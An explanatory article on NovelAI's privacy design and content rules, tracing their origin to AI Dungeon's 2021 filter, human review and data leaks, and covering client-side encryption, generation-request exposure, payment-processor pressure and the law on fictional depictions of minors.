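# NovelAI's privacy and content policy for AI storytelling

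## AI Dungeon's 2021 filter and the review of private stories

NovelAI is a subscription storytelling service in which a user and a language model take turns writing. The company Anlatan has run it since 2021, and subscribers can also generate anime-style images. Anlatan promises that it cannot read the stories its users store, and it sets few limits on what they write in private. The history of an older service, AI Dungeon, helps explain these terms. In April 2021 its maker, the Utah startup Latitude, began filtering private stories (those the user has not published or shared) and having staff read some of them. Many players protested, and NovelAI appeared in the same weeks.

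### How the model continues a story

A language model takes a piece of text and predicts what comes next. Aaron Reed's *2019*, in 50 Years of Text Games, gives the example "Would you prefer chicken or". OpenAI's GPT models will probably continue it with "beef?" or "fish?", because similar sentences continued that way in the human writing OpenAI trained them on. In AI Dungeon, the player types an action or a line of narration, the service sends it to the model, and the model returns the next passage. The player can keep the passage, edit it or ask for another before typing again.

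The model keeps no map, inventory or list of characters, so anything it needs to use must be in the generation request, the text that the service sends it. Latitude's requests eventually included the player's latest input, any facts the player had pinned, and the last eight exchanges between player and model. The request's length is limited by the context window, the amount of text, counted in tokens (word pieces), that a model can process at once. The service therefore sends a private story, section by section, to whoever runs the model. The model's own sentences are also sent back to it as input on the next turn, which later caused problems for players.

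Nick Walton built the first version of AI Dungeon at a hackathon in spring 2019, while he was a student at Brigham Young University. The version that became popular that December ran on GPT-2, which OpenAI had released for anyone to download. It drew 100,000 players in a week and more than a million by February 2020, and Walton founded Latitude with his brother Alan. In mid-2020 Latitude added GPT-3, a far larger model. In Publishers Weekly's *AI Storytelling Game May Expand Publishing's Horizons* (2020), Janelle Shane, who writes about AI, noted that GPT-3 was more coherent and had a longer memory.

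OpenAI charged customers to send text to GPT-3 and get back a continuation, and it set the terms of use. Latitude had no other supplier of language models at the time. AI Dungeon's freedom depended on an exemption from OpenAI's filters. Wired's *It Began as an AI-Fueled Dungeon Game. It Got Much Darker* (2021) reports that OpenAI made most customers use its filters against profanity, hate speech and sexual content, but exempted Latitude.

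### The test filter of April 26

Sexual content had been part of AI Dungeon from the start. Walton acknowledged on Reddit in December 2019 that some players had sent him output that made them uncomfortable, and players soon complained that the game sometimes wrote children into sexual scenes. Latitude added an optional safe mode and banned players when it learned they had generated sexual content involving children, but otherwise it mostly left people alone. In February 2021 Walton told Utah Business that the company was less interested in clamping down than in giving users ways to avoid what they did not want to see.

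OpenAI and Latitude give different accounts of what changed that spring. OpenAI told Wired that in April a new monitoring system had revealed players typing words that led the game to produce sexual stories involving children, and that it asked Latitude to act immediately. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, said, "Content moderation decisions are difficult in some cases, but not this one." In AI Dungeon's *OpenAI and Filters*, a later page of apology and explanation, Latitude says that it learned of the problem in early 2021, when players were publishing such stories, and that it opened the conversation with OpenAI. Both accounts could be true, since Latitude could see what players published while OpenAI could monitor the requests that reached its model. But Latitude wrote its version well after the events, when it had a reputation to repair, so it is weak evidence of who acted first.

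OpenAI changed its content policy to prohibit sexual content involving children, and Latitude supported the change. Latitude objects to the means and the deadline. By its account, it could either build its own filter in a very short time or adopt OpenAI's, which also blocked sex between adults and the fantasy violence that is hard to leave out of an adventure game. It chose to build its own while facing what it describes as a real risk of a shutdown. OpenAI has not publicly confirmed that description, but it is plausible that Latitude was in that position. An OpenAI spokesperson told Wired in May that Latitude now had to use OpenAI's filtering technology, so Latitude had lost its exemption despite choosing to build its own filter.

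Latitude switched on a test version of its filter on April 26 without announcing it. Players writing sexual stories began to get an error message to the effect that the AI did not know what to say, and they spent a day guessing why. Latitude explained in a blog post on April 27 that the test targeted sexual or suggestive content involving minors, including fantasy content. It promised to keep supporting consensual adult content, violence and profanity. According to ActuIA, the post also disclosed that Latitude reviewed flagged content to improve the system, enforce its policies and comply with the law.

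The filter worked badly. Its most famous false positive was a mention of an "8-year-old laptop". In Vice's *Text Adventure Game Community In Chaos Over Moderators Reading Their Erotica*, one player described a story in which a ballerina twisted her ankle. The filter flagged the story right after a swear word. In the same player's story about a mother, the filter stopped the model from mentioning her children at all, even when she hugged them goodbye before work. TechSpot found a player whom the filter had flagged for describing a British boy in a green jacket. Players also posted screenshots of text that the filter should have caught but didn't.

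These are the mistakes one would expect from software that matches words without understanding the scene, and Techdirt's *Content Moderation Case Study* describes the first filter as a blocklist, a list of forbidden terms. It is harder to say how often the filter misfired, because angry players chose the screenshots and Latitude published no error rate. Screen Rant, in an article it updated in June 2021, judged that the system mostly worked and that false flags seemed to be exceptions. But Latitude later admitted that even players who understood OpenAI's policy had trouble writing stories because of all the false positives. A company has little reason to exaggerate such a failure, so its admission should probably count for more than a reviewer's brief test.

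### Human review and automatic bans

The filter was unreliable, and its flags determined which private stories a person would read. Latitude explained the review procedure on Discord, a chat platform where many players gathered. The reviewer would stop reading if a flagged story looked like a false positive, but might check the user's other stories for signs of prohibited use if the flag looked correct. Walton told Vice that staff looked at stories only in "very few cases" and that the reviewer was a Latitude developer.

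A reviewer had to read at least part of a story to find out that the flag was wrong. Every false positive that went to review therefore exposed some innocent private writing, and the filter produced many of them. Walton's assurance also covered only the number of stories that staff opened, so it did not help the users whose stories were among them.

Latitude also let software ban players, and it later conceded that the first version of the filters had banned some by mistake, including players who had not written the words in question. Community members found unsafe text in the data Latitude had used to fine-tune its model, the extra training that taught a general model to write interactive fiction. Latitude removed the text and trained a new model, then found that OpenAI's underlying model had also been trained on unsafe text. The game could therefore produce prohibited content unprompted,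 and the filter could ban the player for it. An anonymous commenter on Techdirt's case study described this from the player's side: the model wrote a passage, the player continued, the passage went back to the model as part of the next request, and a ban followed. One anonymous comment is weak evidence, but it is consistent with how generation requests work and with Latitude's statement that AI Dungeon had banned people for content they did not write.

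### What the players objected to

Users reacted fiercely, and subscribers announced they were cancelling. AI Dungeon's rating in the Google Play store, once as high as 4.8, fell to 2.6 within about three weeks. Volunteer moderators on Discord effectively closed their server for a time so they could sleep.

Hardly any of the players reporters quoted defended the prohibited content. A player called Mimi, who estimated she had written more than a million words with the game, told Wired that the community felt betrayed because Latitude would scan and read private fiction. She and others accepted that the company should police what was publicly visible. Another player, quoted by Utah Business from Discord, thought almost everyone could accept the current ban but found it hard to invest in a product whose enforcement may widen arbitrarily. That worry was reasonable, since Latitude's supplier already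 offered a broader filter.

Some players had more at stake than entertainment. A married man told Vice that he used the game to explore sexual fantasies that his wife did not share. A survivor of child sexual abuse, who went by the name CabbieCat, used it to work through the abuse and valued being able to pause or edit a scene at will. CabbieCat compared the new policy to learning that there had been a hidden camera in the bedroom all along. Such a case is hard for any filter that works by topic, because a survivor's story and a prohibited one may share most of their vocabulary. To tell them apart, a reviewer has to read something close to a diary.

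One player asked on Twitter how the filter would protect any real person. Altman's reason did not depend on harm to a real person. He said that this was not a future for AI that anyone wanted, which is a claim about what a company should let its technology produce. Much of the dispute is about who is responsible for the writing. The players thought of the stories as their own private fiction, but OpenAI's model composed most of the sentences, on request and for money. That gives the company a stronger claim to refuse than the maker of a word processor would have. It doesn't give the company the right to read everything its customers write. A model can refuse to generate text without anyone reading the stories, and Latitude's players objected most to having people read them.

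### The API vulnerability

Meanwhile, players learned that someone outside the company had been reading their stories too. A researcher with the username AetherDevSecOps had found a flaw in AI Dungeon's API, the interface through which the app exchanges data with Latitude's servers. The flaw let outsiders download unpublished stories in bulk, at about a thousand requests a minute. The researcher found it on April 18, collected data over a few hours, and told Latitude on April 19. At the end of the month, after Latitude had fixed the flaw, the researcher published a write-up, which survives as a repost in Symmetrical Data Security's *Leak in AI Dungeon made all stories publicly accessible* (2021). The researcher said they went public because they had reported the same flaw once before and it had returned.

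The download covered all of the roughly 343,000 stories that players created from April 15 up to the start of April 19. The researcher then removed multiplayer games, copied stories, opening prompts, everything the model had written, and any stories beyond each user's first five. That left 188,000 stories with 3.9 million passages that players had typed. The researcher sorted these stories by keyword. A story counted as explicit if it contained even one word that people use only in a sexual sense, and as "not safe for work" if its only matches were more ambiguous words. By this count, 31.4% of the stories were explicit, and 46.3% were either explicit or not safe for work.

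The researcher called the percentages lower bounds because the word list was incomplete. Leaving out the model's text would also make them too low. Still, one stray word was enough to classify a whole story, so the larger figure in particular may include many stories that are only crude. Vice's statement that roughly half of the game's content was porn relies on that larger figure and overstates it.

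The figures also don't show what share of players wrote explicit stories, although the researcher went from counting stories to describing "almost half of the userbase". With at most five stories per user, the 59,100 explicit stories could have come from fewer than 12,000 people or from as many as 59,100. Depending on how the remaining stories were spread, anywhere from about 8% to 100% of the players in the sample could have written an explicit one. Both extremes are unrealistic, but the published numbers are not detailed enough to narrow the range. The sample also covers only four days. It includes no count of sexual content involving children, so it is not evidence for or against OpenAI's reason for acting. It is strong evidence that sexual writing was a common use of the service, which made theft of the stored stories a serious danger. The researcher compared such a theft to the hacking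 of an adult website, which would create the same opportunities for blackmail.

Latitude told its users about the incident almost six months later. Gizmodo Australia, citing that notice, reported that the researcher had obtained usernames and unpublished stories, but no passwords or email addresses. In *2021 API Vulnerability*, Latitude admits that it took too long to disclose the incident and says that, to its knowledge, nobody else used the flaw. The researcher reported deleting the data, but outsiders cannot verify this.

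### The Taskup leak

On May 27, 2021, Latitude learned that around 100 excerpts from AI Dungeon stories had appeared on 4chan, an anonymous message board. According to Latitude's account in AI Dungeon's *Taskup Data Incident*, a single contractor at Taskup, a company used by OpenAI's data-labelling vendor, posted the excerpts. The contractor was labelling text to help OpenAI better detect sexual content involving children. Many players had feared that Latitude's staff would mishandle their writing, but they had no reason to expect a leak from this source. Latitude says that OpenAI had shared the AI Dungeon material without Latitude's knowledge or permission.

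The contractor also claimed to hold information that could identify a player. None of it became public. Latitude thinks the player may have typed real names and places into a story. OpenAI stopped sending samples to the vendor. Latitude was again slow to tell its players, which it blames on legal advice and a requirement that OpenAI approve its announcements.

This account is Latitude's own, and it places most of the fault on others. If it is accurate, Latitude could not have kept its players' stories private through its own policy alone, because each generation request sent a copy of the text to another company. The leak also resulted from the effort to detect prohibited content, which was why the contractor had the excerpts.

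### The end of human review

In mid-August Latitude announced a new arrangement with OpenAI. When a request triggered OpenAI's filter, the game would no longer stop. Latitude would send the request to its own models, which were slower but were subject only to Latitude's content policy. Players could then write content that Latitude allowed and OpenAI did not, and they would see fewer wrongful flags.

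Meanwhile, OpenAI's rules were moving further from Latitude's. Steven Adler, who led OpenAI's product safety team in the spring of 2021, described the episode in an October 2025 New York Times essay, which also ran in DT Next as *Moral hazard*. He wrote that after months of debate over user freedom, OpenAI prohibited all erotic uses of its models. His team worried about the intensity of users' emotional attachment to chatbots and about people with mental health problems, and it had no tools for managing erotic use safely. Altman had given Wired a different reason. The concern Adler described covers lawful fiction about adults, which Latitude had promised players it would keep supporting. In October 2025, OpenAI announced that it would allow erotic content for verified adults.

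Latitude says OpenAI's terms required it to have people read players' stories. It came to agree with players that the practice invaded their privacy, and ended it in August 2021, about four months after it began. Since then, its stated rule has been that no human moderates unpublished content.

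## How NovelAI encrypts stories and what stays readable

NovelAI protects stored stories with client-side encryption, in which the user's device encrypts each story with a key that the company does not hold. This is supposed to leave staff unable to read the stories, whereas Latitude stopped reading private stories by making a rule but kept the technical means to open them. "We can not access or read your stories," Anlatan writes in NovelAI's *Frequently Asked Questions*. This appears to be accurate for stored stories, but generation requests do not have the same protection because the model needs readable text.

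### How login unlocks a story

The fullest account of the design is *Privacy and Security*, a page in an unofficial knowledge base for NovelAI users. Each story has its own encryption key, and these keys are stored together in an encrypted keystore. When the user logs in, the browser derives another key from the login details and uses it to decrypt the keystore. It then uses the matching story key to decrypt the story the user wants. All of this happens on the user's device, and the browser encrypts the story again before saving it to the server. The server holds the encrypted stories and a record of which account owns each one.

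The password therefore both logs the user in and unlocks the keystore. If the browser sent the password to the server, Anlatan could derive the same key and read everything. The usual solution is to send a hash, a value easy to compute from the password but very hard to turn back into it. Notesnook's *How is my data encrypted?* describes this method for a note-taking app, where the password never leaves the device. NovelAI seems to do something similar. *novelai-api*, an independent program for connecting to the service, logs in with an access key computed from the username and password. It can also report which of a user's stored items it fails to decrypt. So people outside the company have decrypted NovelAI content with their own software, which is better evidence for the design than the company's own description.

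Sources disagree about which cipher NovelAI uses. *Privacy and Security*, a knowledge-base page, names AES-256, a widely used standard. *NovelAI*, a review of the service (Paige, 2026), names XSalsa20 and adds that the browser derives the key from the password with Argon2, a deliberately slow hashing method. XSalsa20 is perhaps more likely, because the review is more specific and part of the knowledge-base page is marked as a placeholder, but neither source is first-hand. The difference matters little, since both ciphers use 256-bit keys and nobody has published a practical way to break either.

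A thief who copied the database would do better to guess passwords, deriving a key from each guess and checking whether it decrypts the keystore. If NovelAI uses Argon2, each guess is slow and takes a lot of computation, which protects a long random password very well but not one like "password123". The claim in *Privacy and Security* that a thief could recover no legible data from the servers is therefore too strong.

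Another weakness of encrypting stories inside a web page is that Anlatan supplies the code that does it. A dishonest company, or an intruder who controlled its website, could supply altered code that sent the user's password to the server. Someone inspecting the code might notice, and there is no sign that this has happened. But NovelAI's claim that it cannot read stored stories applies only to its current software.

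### Forgotten and changed passwords

A user who knows the current password can change it safely, because the browser still has the old key and can decrypt everything with it. According to *Privacy and Security*, a password change re-encrypts all of the user's content under the new key. In principle, the browser would only need to re-encrypt the keystore, since the story keys inside it can stay the same.

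A user who has forgotten the password no longer has the old key. Anlatan can let the user back into the account, but it can't decrypt the keystore, and without the keystore the stories can't be read. Resetting the password therefore deletes every story stored on the server. NovelAI warns users first and describes resets as the most common reason people lose stories stored there.

Paige takes this loss as proof that nobody has a back door. The loss is consistent with that, but a company that secretly kept a copy of the key could also delete stories after a reset. The outside program that decrypts stories on the user's machine is more informative, although it can't rule out a hidden copy either.

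Users can guard against the loss by downloading their stories, one at a time or all together. They can also store stories only in the browser, but NovelAI advises against this because clearing the browser's data deletes them. Even with local storage, the browser must send text to the model to get a continuation. Some services with client-side encryption give users a recovery key to write down, which prevents most such losses but creates another secret to protect.

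### How much of a story one request reveals

NovelAI acknowledges that generation requests contain "unencrypted bits of your story". Their size depends on the context window, which holds up to 8,192 tokens according to the FAQ, or about 32,768 characters at four characters per token. One request could therefore reveal about 55% of a private story of 60,000 characters (roughly 10,000 words).

That limit is out of date for the newest models. NovelAI's *Models* gives a range of 28,672 to 36,864 tokens for Xialong and GLM-4.6, and NovelAI's *Subscription* lists 28,672 for Opus, the most expensive tier. The example story now fits in a single request, with room for most of another story of the same length. The table applies the same four-character estimate to the older and newer limits.

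| Model or limit | Tokens | Approximate characters | Share of a 60,000-character story |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sigurd, released in June 2021 | 2,048 | 8,192 | 14% |
| Lowest tier, according to the FAQ | 3,072 | 12,288 | 20% |
| Kayra, released in 2023 and still available | 8,192 | 32,768 | 55% |
| Xialong and GLM-4.6 | 28,672 to 36,864 | 114,688 to 147,456 | 100% |

Writers want larger context windows because the model can use more of the story at once. But they also increase how much text someone could read by intercepting a single request, from a few pages in 2021 to a complete short story today.

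The percentages are upper limits because the window also holds the user's notes on characters, places and plot. These notes are private too, and they go to the server in the same readable form. NovelAI's *Advanced Settings* describes a Context Viewer that shows users the text given to the model.

*Changes from Previous Models to GLM*, another page of the unofficial knowledge base, describes how the service handles longer stories with GLM. Each time the text fills the context window, the service drops roughly the oldest 8,000 tokens and lets the story grow into the space. For a novel of 600,000 characters, no single request could contain more than about a quarter of the text. But if the user wrote the whole novel with the model, all of it passed through the servers at some point, because every passage was once near the end.

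Each passage is also sent many times. If each turn adds 400 characters to the story, a passage stays in an 8,192-token window for about 80 requests, so an eavesdropper who misses it once has many more chances to intercept it.

The browser sends text in readable form unless that text is outside the context window every time the user asks for a continuation. If a writer pasted a finished 60,000-character story into NovelAI and asked Kayra for a new ending, roughly the first 27,000 characters would never leave the browser in readable form. With Xialong, the first request would send the whole story.

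### The promise not to log

The browser sends each request over HTTPS, the standard encryption for web traffic, so someone on the same Wi-Fi network can't read it. HTTPS protects the request only until it reaches the server. Anlatan runs its own API, and its models run on machines from CoreWeave, a cloud computing company. Ordinary GPUs, the chips that do the model's calculations, cannot work on encrypted text, although special hardware could partly close this gap in protection.

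NovelAI says it does not store or log the readable text. It says the same about image prompts, uploaded pictures and the images its models generate. Users must download generated images to keep them. CoreWeave advertised "the privacy of full encryption" in a customer story about NovelAI. This is misleading, because CoreWeave's machines can process the requests only if the text is readable there.

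Users can check the encryption much more easily than the promise not to keep logs. A technically skilled user can watch the browser upload an encrypted story and read the code that encrypted it. But only Anlatan and CoreWeave control the servers, so outsiders can't see what happens there after the model replies. Proving that no log exists is hard in any case.

There are some reasons to believe the promise. Anlatan sells privacy to people who care about it, so a hidden archive would be ruinous if it came out. It also runs its own models, so no outside supplier receives the text and can pass it on, as OpenAI did with AI Dungeon stories that a Taskup contractor later leaked. An independent audit would be stronger evidence, but NovelAI's FAQ does not cite one.

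Even if a "not stored" claim is honest, traces of a story may outlast the request. According to *Changes from Previous Models to GLM*, the context window moves in large steps partly because this helps with caching. Language-model services commonly cache the results of earlier calculations so that the model needn't process the whole story again on every turn. If Anlatan does this, data computed from a story stays in the server's memory for a while between requests, though this is very different from keeping a permanent log.

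### Latitude's case for server-side keys

AI Dungeon also encrypts its stories, but its developer, Latitude, holds the keys on its servers and can decrypt what it stores. On a help page about encryption, Latitude argues that keeping keys on the player's device would add only "minimal" security, because the model needs plaintext and readable text has to travel between the device and the model's servers either way. Latitude also says that thousands of its players would have permanently lost their accounts and stories with device-held keys, and that server-side keys make it easier to support phone apps.

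Latitude is right that someone who can read requests as they arrive gets the same text from either service. But live interception captures only what people write while it is happening, and an archive also contains stories finished or abandoned years ago. *Applied Social Media Lab Launches Encrypted Spaces* (2026), from Harvard's Berkman Klein Center, lists data breaches, legal compulsion and misuse by operators as the dangers of storing data that a server can decrypt. Client-side encryption greatly reduces all three risks.

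In April 2021, a flaw in the API of Latitude's AI Dungeon let a researcher download players' text and sort it. If the encryption keys had been kept on the players' devices, the researcher would have downloaded encrypted files and been unable to read or sort the text.

If faced with a legal demand for stored stories, Latitude could decrypt them and hand them over, while Anlatan could supply only encrypted files and account records. A court might try to make Anlatan record a user's future requests, but that would not recover an old story unless the user opened it and asked the model to continue. An employee with access to server-side keys can browse stored stories, whereas a NovelAI employee would have to tamper with a running system and wait for the user to write something.

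A later breach at AI Dungeon is more favorable to Latitude's argument. According to AI Dungeon's *Unauthorized Access of S3 Buckets on August 15, 2022*, intruders who had changed images on the game's landing page also got into a backup of old model requests. Latitude believes they accessed 54 minutes of data from December 13, 2021. The file contained the text players had sent, the model's replies and anonymous user IDs, but no usernames, passwords or email addresses. The intruders told Latitude they had deleted what they took.

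Client-side encryption of stored stories would not have prevented this, because the text came from a log of requests, where it had been stored in readable form for eight months. Players mainly wanted to know why Latitude had kept it. Latitude removed the backup logs, stopped storing requests unless a user opted in, and said it would consider offering a client-side key.

A service that encrypts stories but logs requests keeps a readable copy of much of its users' writing. The value of NovelAI's encryption therefore depends heavily on Anlatan keeping its promise not to log. If it does, Latitude is badly wrong to call the benefit of encryption "minimal", though that description would be about right if Anlatan broke the promise, at least for stories written with the model.

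As Latitude warns, users who forget their password could lose their stories. Someone playing a casual fantasy adventure is probably more likely to forget a password than to be harmed by a stolen archive, but someone writing about their own abuse may reasonably prefer to risk losing the text. An optional client-side key would let each of them choose. Latitude still says on its help page, which carries a 2023 copyright notice, that it may consider this option.

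### Account data and the October 2022 breach

Only the user holds the key that encrypts stories, but it doesn't protect other account information, which Anlatan needs to run the service. Anlatan must know who has subscribed, at which tier, and which encrypted files belong to whom. Chargebee, an outside company, processes the payments. NovelAI allows only one active subscription per identity and refuses to add another for someone at the same address, so it or Chargebee must be able to compare customers' details.

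NovelAI's terms make a looser commitment about user information in general. *Information is provided about security practices* (ChemicalSkylines, 2022), an entry on a site where volunteers annotate terms of service, quotes a section that promises "strict data access controls, encryption methods, and physical controls". This promise is generic and leaves the company able to read the data. A thief who got the account records could learn who subscribes to NovelAI without learning what they write.

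On October 6, 2022, three days after launching its image generator, NovelAI suffered a breach in which its source code leaked. Anlatan sent a takedown notice to GitHub, a site that hosts software, complaining that a user was distributing its model and development code and backend infrastructure called hydra, apparently from the same leak. The notice is a copyright complaint about software, so it is poor evidence on whether the intruders also reached user data.

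The stolen code would not by itself have let anyone read users' stories. Good encryption stays secure even when an attacker knows how it works, and the keys to NovelAI's stories depend on users' passwords, which are not in the code. The software leak hardly tested the encryption, as the theft of the story database would. But it did show that intruders could get into Anlatan's systems. That is a greater risk for generation requests, because an intruder who reached the running servers could copy readable text as it arrived, even if Anlatan logged nothing.

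## What NovelAI allows in private writing, images and public posts

NovelAI launched in a basic form on April 28, 2021, two days after AI Dungeon turned on its test filter. CoreWeave, which hosts the models, says in a customer story that the team had a working prototype within two days of joining forces. Subscribers got access to a beta in mid-June. They could load old story files and continue with characters they already knew, which presumably suited people leaving AI Dungeon. By October the service had more than 10,000 active subscribers.

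The clearest account of NovelAI's link with AI Dungeon comes from a commenter on Reddit, replying to the October 2022 announcement of the image generator by ainiwaffles, NovelAI's community manager. The commenter recalled that several AI Dungeon users had joined to build a private alternative that welcomed sexual content. The commenter had followed the project since it was little more than a Discord channel, but denied working for it. The dates fit, though this is a fan's memory of events eighteen months earlier.

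### The company's reasons

In its FAQ, NovelAI promises "an unprecedented level of freedom" and an experience "in line with your rights to privacy and transparency". The launch notice on Product Hunt, a site where companies present new products, promises nearly the same freedom. A later notice there says the image generator lets users visualize their ideas "without limitations".

These slogans leave out why the freedom should extend to sexual or violent material and where it ends. People who use NovelAI or sell to it make a fuller case. The same Reddit commenter credited the developers with a "strong philosophical and ethical value set" that embraces privacy and anonymity. In its customer story, CoreWeave praises "infinite freedom" and the relief of talking to an AI about anything without judgment. These arguments probably rest on the view, held by AI Dungeon's players, that a private story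 is its writer's own business, like a diary.

That view assumes the user is an author. CoreWeave says authors were the largest group of users in 2021, but it also describes a growing group who came for companionship, and says that for many players the characters "become almost like family". CoreWeave presents this as a selling point, but similar attachments worried OpenAI's product safety team that year. The diary comparison only partly answers that worry, because it has little bearing on whether a companion is good for the person using it.

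NovelAI's claim to transparency is weaker than its claim to privacy. The company says that a team curates and cleans the text used to train its models, and that it has no plans to publish its fine-tuning dataset. Training text strongly affects what a model will write, as Latitude discovered when unsafe passages turned up in its own data. Users can see every setting in NovelAI's editor, but they can't see which text the company trained on or removed.

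### Independence from a model supplier

NovelAI could keep its promise of freedom because Anlatan ran the models itself. The first two text models, Calliope and Sigurd, were adapted from GPT-Neo and GPT-J, which the research group EleutherAI had released for anyone to download. EleutherAI received no generation requests, so it didn't have the power OpenAI had over Latitude to monitor requests, demand a filter or cut off the service.

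The FAQ gives a more technical reason for using open models. They let the company experiment and add features, and its own models give it "even greater freedoms" to make improvements. The FAQ doesn't mention avoiding another company's content rules, but given the launch date, that was very likely part of the attraction.

Early subscribers accepted a much smaller model, GPT-J, in return for fewer restrictions. GPT-J has 6 billion parameters, the numbers a model learns in training, while the largest GPT-3 has 175 billion. The gap in quality mattered less as better open models appeared, and NovelAI has since used Meta's Llama 3 and GLM-4.6 as well as models it trained itself.

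Open models can still come with conditions, so NovelAI never had a licence to let users do whatever they wanted with Stable Diffusion or Llama 3. NovelAI adapted Stable Diffusion to make its first image generator. The model's licence forbids unlawful use and any use "for the purpose of exploiting, harming or attempting to exploit or harm minors". Anyone who offers an adapted version online must pass those restrictions on to users in an enforceable form. Llama 3 also has an acceptable-use policy. Neither developer can see what NovelAI's subscribers generate, so these conditions are much harder to enforce than OpenAI's were.

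### Hosting and payment

Anlatan still depends on outside companies to run its machines and collect its money, which gives them power over its service. Civitai, a site for sharing AI image models, temporarily lost the ability to generate sexual images in December 2023. 404 Media's *Civitai and OctoML Introduce Radical New Measures to Stop Abuse* reports that Civitai then told users the feature could return because it had found a potential new "inference partner", a company willing to run the models. CoreWeave fills that role for NovelAI. It advertised NovelAI's freedom in 2021, but it could change its position.

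Payment firms may be the greater risk, because NovelAI depends on subscriptions of $10 to $25 a month and sales of image credits, and has no free version beyond a short trial. In 2025 Civitai banned models that imitate real people, citing payment processors and new laws, according to 404 Media's *Civitai Ban of Real People Content Deals Major Blow*. Fansly, where creators sell adult material to subscribers, effectively banned furries, the human-like animal characters of a large fan community. Fansly said processors were classifying some of this art as simulated bestiality, according to 404 Media's *Massive Creator Platform Fansly Bans Furries*.

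That last case closely resembles NovelAI's, since NovelAI launched a furry image model alongside its anime one. But Fansly's creators sell their pictures, while NovelAI's users can keep theirs private. A payment firm can't inspect private images, but it can read the company's advertising and may decide on that basis whether to keep serving it. The FAQ has instructions for moving to a new payment processor, so Anlatan has changed at least one processor. The card networks behind the processors would be much harder to replace.

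### Private text and images

An undated user guide, *Guide for Novel AI image generation*, quotes the broadest statement of what NovelAI permits, from the company's website: "No censorship or guidelines - anything goes!" When image generation launched in 2022, users understood the policy differently. One said there were no filters or limitations, another said NovelAI did not censor legal sexual content, and a third assumed that the terms of service ruled out harmful material. The second and third accounts are more believable, because a company can't exempt its customers from criminal law and the Stable Diffusion licence required some restrictions.

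Volunteers who annotate terms of service have recorded two other parts of the agreement. *You are not being tracked* (ChemicalSkylines, 2022) quotes clause 6.5: "We do not log the content of your requests without your explicit consent." This is slightly looser than the FAQ, which makes no exception for consent. *You maintain ownership of your content* (HeaderOvershoot, 2022) quotes the other part, which leaves users with "all rights and ownership" of their content unless they and Anlatan agree otherwise.

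Users are also responsible for the content they own. NovelAI tells them to check that anything they publish does not infringe copyright, and it disclaims responsibility for how they use images outside the service. Such terms are common among AI companies, but they are a little hard on users, who did not choose the training data and may not recognise a passage the model has reproduced from someone's novel.

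Inside the editor, users have most of the control over content. Phrase Bias makes the model more or less likely to use words the user chooses, and the image generator has a field for "undesired content". A writer who never wants a child to appear in a scene can make the related words less likely. This resembles what Nick Walton wanted for AI Dungeon before OpenAI intervened, though it protects only users who choose to use these tools.

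In 2022 the image generator also let any subscriber switch between a "curated" anime model, which limited sexual content, and a "full" one. One subscriber complained of getting almost nothing sexual, and another guessed that NovelAI had banned genitals. The first soon found that they had picked the curated model.

### Explore and public posts

NovelAI has much stricter rules for Explore, its gallery for sharing images and the prompts behind them. Posts appear there only if a user uploads them. Under NovelAI's upload guidelines, staff review every post by hand and may reject it at their discretion. The guidelines prohibit sexual content, advertising, and the names of artists or copyrighted characters.

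They also exclude three tools that work from an existing picture. Image-to-image makes a new image from an uploaded one, inpainting redraws part of an image, and character reference copies a character's appearance. The FAQ says these are "harder to moderate and easier to misuse". It also says that Explore exists so that people can reuse each other's prompts, and prompts used with these tools don't work without the original picture.

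In the month the image generator launched, someone took a *Genshin Impact* drawing that an artist was still working on during a livestream, finished it with AI, posted it first and then demanded credit, according to Kotaku. A reviewer would have had little chance of spotting the theft from the finished picture alone, and the written prompt would not have revealed it because the stolen part was in the uploaded image.

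All three tools remain available in private. NovelAI seems to accept the risk of misuse when it cannot see the result, but not when the result would appear under its own name. Publication gives a picture an audience and can injure somebody who would never have known about a private copy, which is a reason for the distinction even if one could call it hypocritical. AI Dungeon's players had made the same distinction when they accepted moderation of public stories.

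Explore is also much easier to police than private writing would be, because reviewers look at single images that people choose to submit. NovelAI plans to add text, and reviewing a novel would take far longer than reviewing a drawing.

### Artists' objections

The image generator drew complaints as soon as it appeared. NovelAI said on Twitter that it had trained the model on Danbooru, an image board whose users label pictures in great detail. Many of those pictures were reposts from Twitter and the art site Pixiv, and the artists had not agreed to the training. Danbooru said it had no connection with NovelAI and did not condone its actions.

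Some NovelAI customers were uneasy about the training. One Reddit commenter did not consider it plagiarism, but thought it "slimy" to build a product from free art and volunteers' labels and then restrict access for the people who had supplied them. Another replied that anyone who thought the company's work was worth so little should do it themselves. Keeping finished images private does not affect this dispute, because the artists object to what Anlatan did before any subscriber typed a prompt. Explore's ban on artists' names gives them some protection, but it covers only public posts.

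### Sexualised drawings of child-like characters

A more serious criticism concerned drawings of characters who look like children. On October 4, 2022, the day after the launch, the Taiwanese gaming site 4Gamers reported that NovelAI's most discussed feature was the large number of "loli" drawings it produced, meaning drawings of young girl characters, which are not necessarily sexual. The subjects listed in the article ranged from angels and queens to swimsuits. The article is good evidence that users were making many pictures of child-like characters, but it doesn't show how many were sexualised. Danbooru's labels covered sexual subjects thoroughly, so the model could probably combine those subjects with child-like characters.

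The argument for allowing such drawings as private fiction is that no child takes part in making them. The US Supreme Court accepted a version of this argument in *Ashcroft v. Free Speech Coalition* (2002), striking down a ban on images that only appeared to show minors. The Court held that such speech "records no crime and creates no victims by its production". The argument is strongest for written stories, including those of abuse survivors.

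This argument is weaker for an image generator. Someone with a pencil can make a few pictures in an evening, while NovelAI estimates that its most expensive subscription allows about 7,000 images a month with the latest model. Older models have no limit. Whether such drawings lead anyone towards abusing children is also an open question, which NovelAI's FAQ does not discuss.

Critics also worry, correctly, that nobody would notice if a subscriber used the service this way, since the company keeps no images. Refusing to serve such users would stop those who lack the equipment or skill to run Stable Diffusion at home, but the most determined could still do so.

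### The law on fictional depictions

Laws differ on whether a depiction that involves no real child is a crime, and most treat drawings more severely than text. Anlatan is headquartered in Delaware, so US law applies to the company, while users must also obey the law where they live.

The US Congress responded to the *Ashcroft* decision with a narrower law in 2003. Section 1466A of the federal criminal code covers drawings and cartoons of minors in sexual situations, mainly where the picture is obscene, even if the minor does not exist. Obscenity depends partly on community standards and on whether the work has serious artistic or other value. *Stanley v. Georgia* (1969) protects the private possession of obscene material at home. In February 2025 a federal judge in Wisconsin relied on that ruling to dismiss a charge of possessing obscene AI-generated images of children, and the government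 appealed. The protection may not help NovelAI's users much, because section 1466A also covers producing and receiving images, and theirs arrive over the internet. Section 1466A does not apply to text, but ordinary obscenity law can, chiefly when someone sells or distributes the text.

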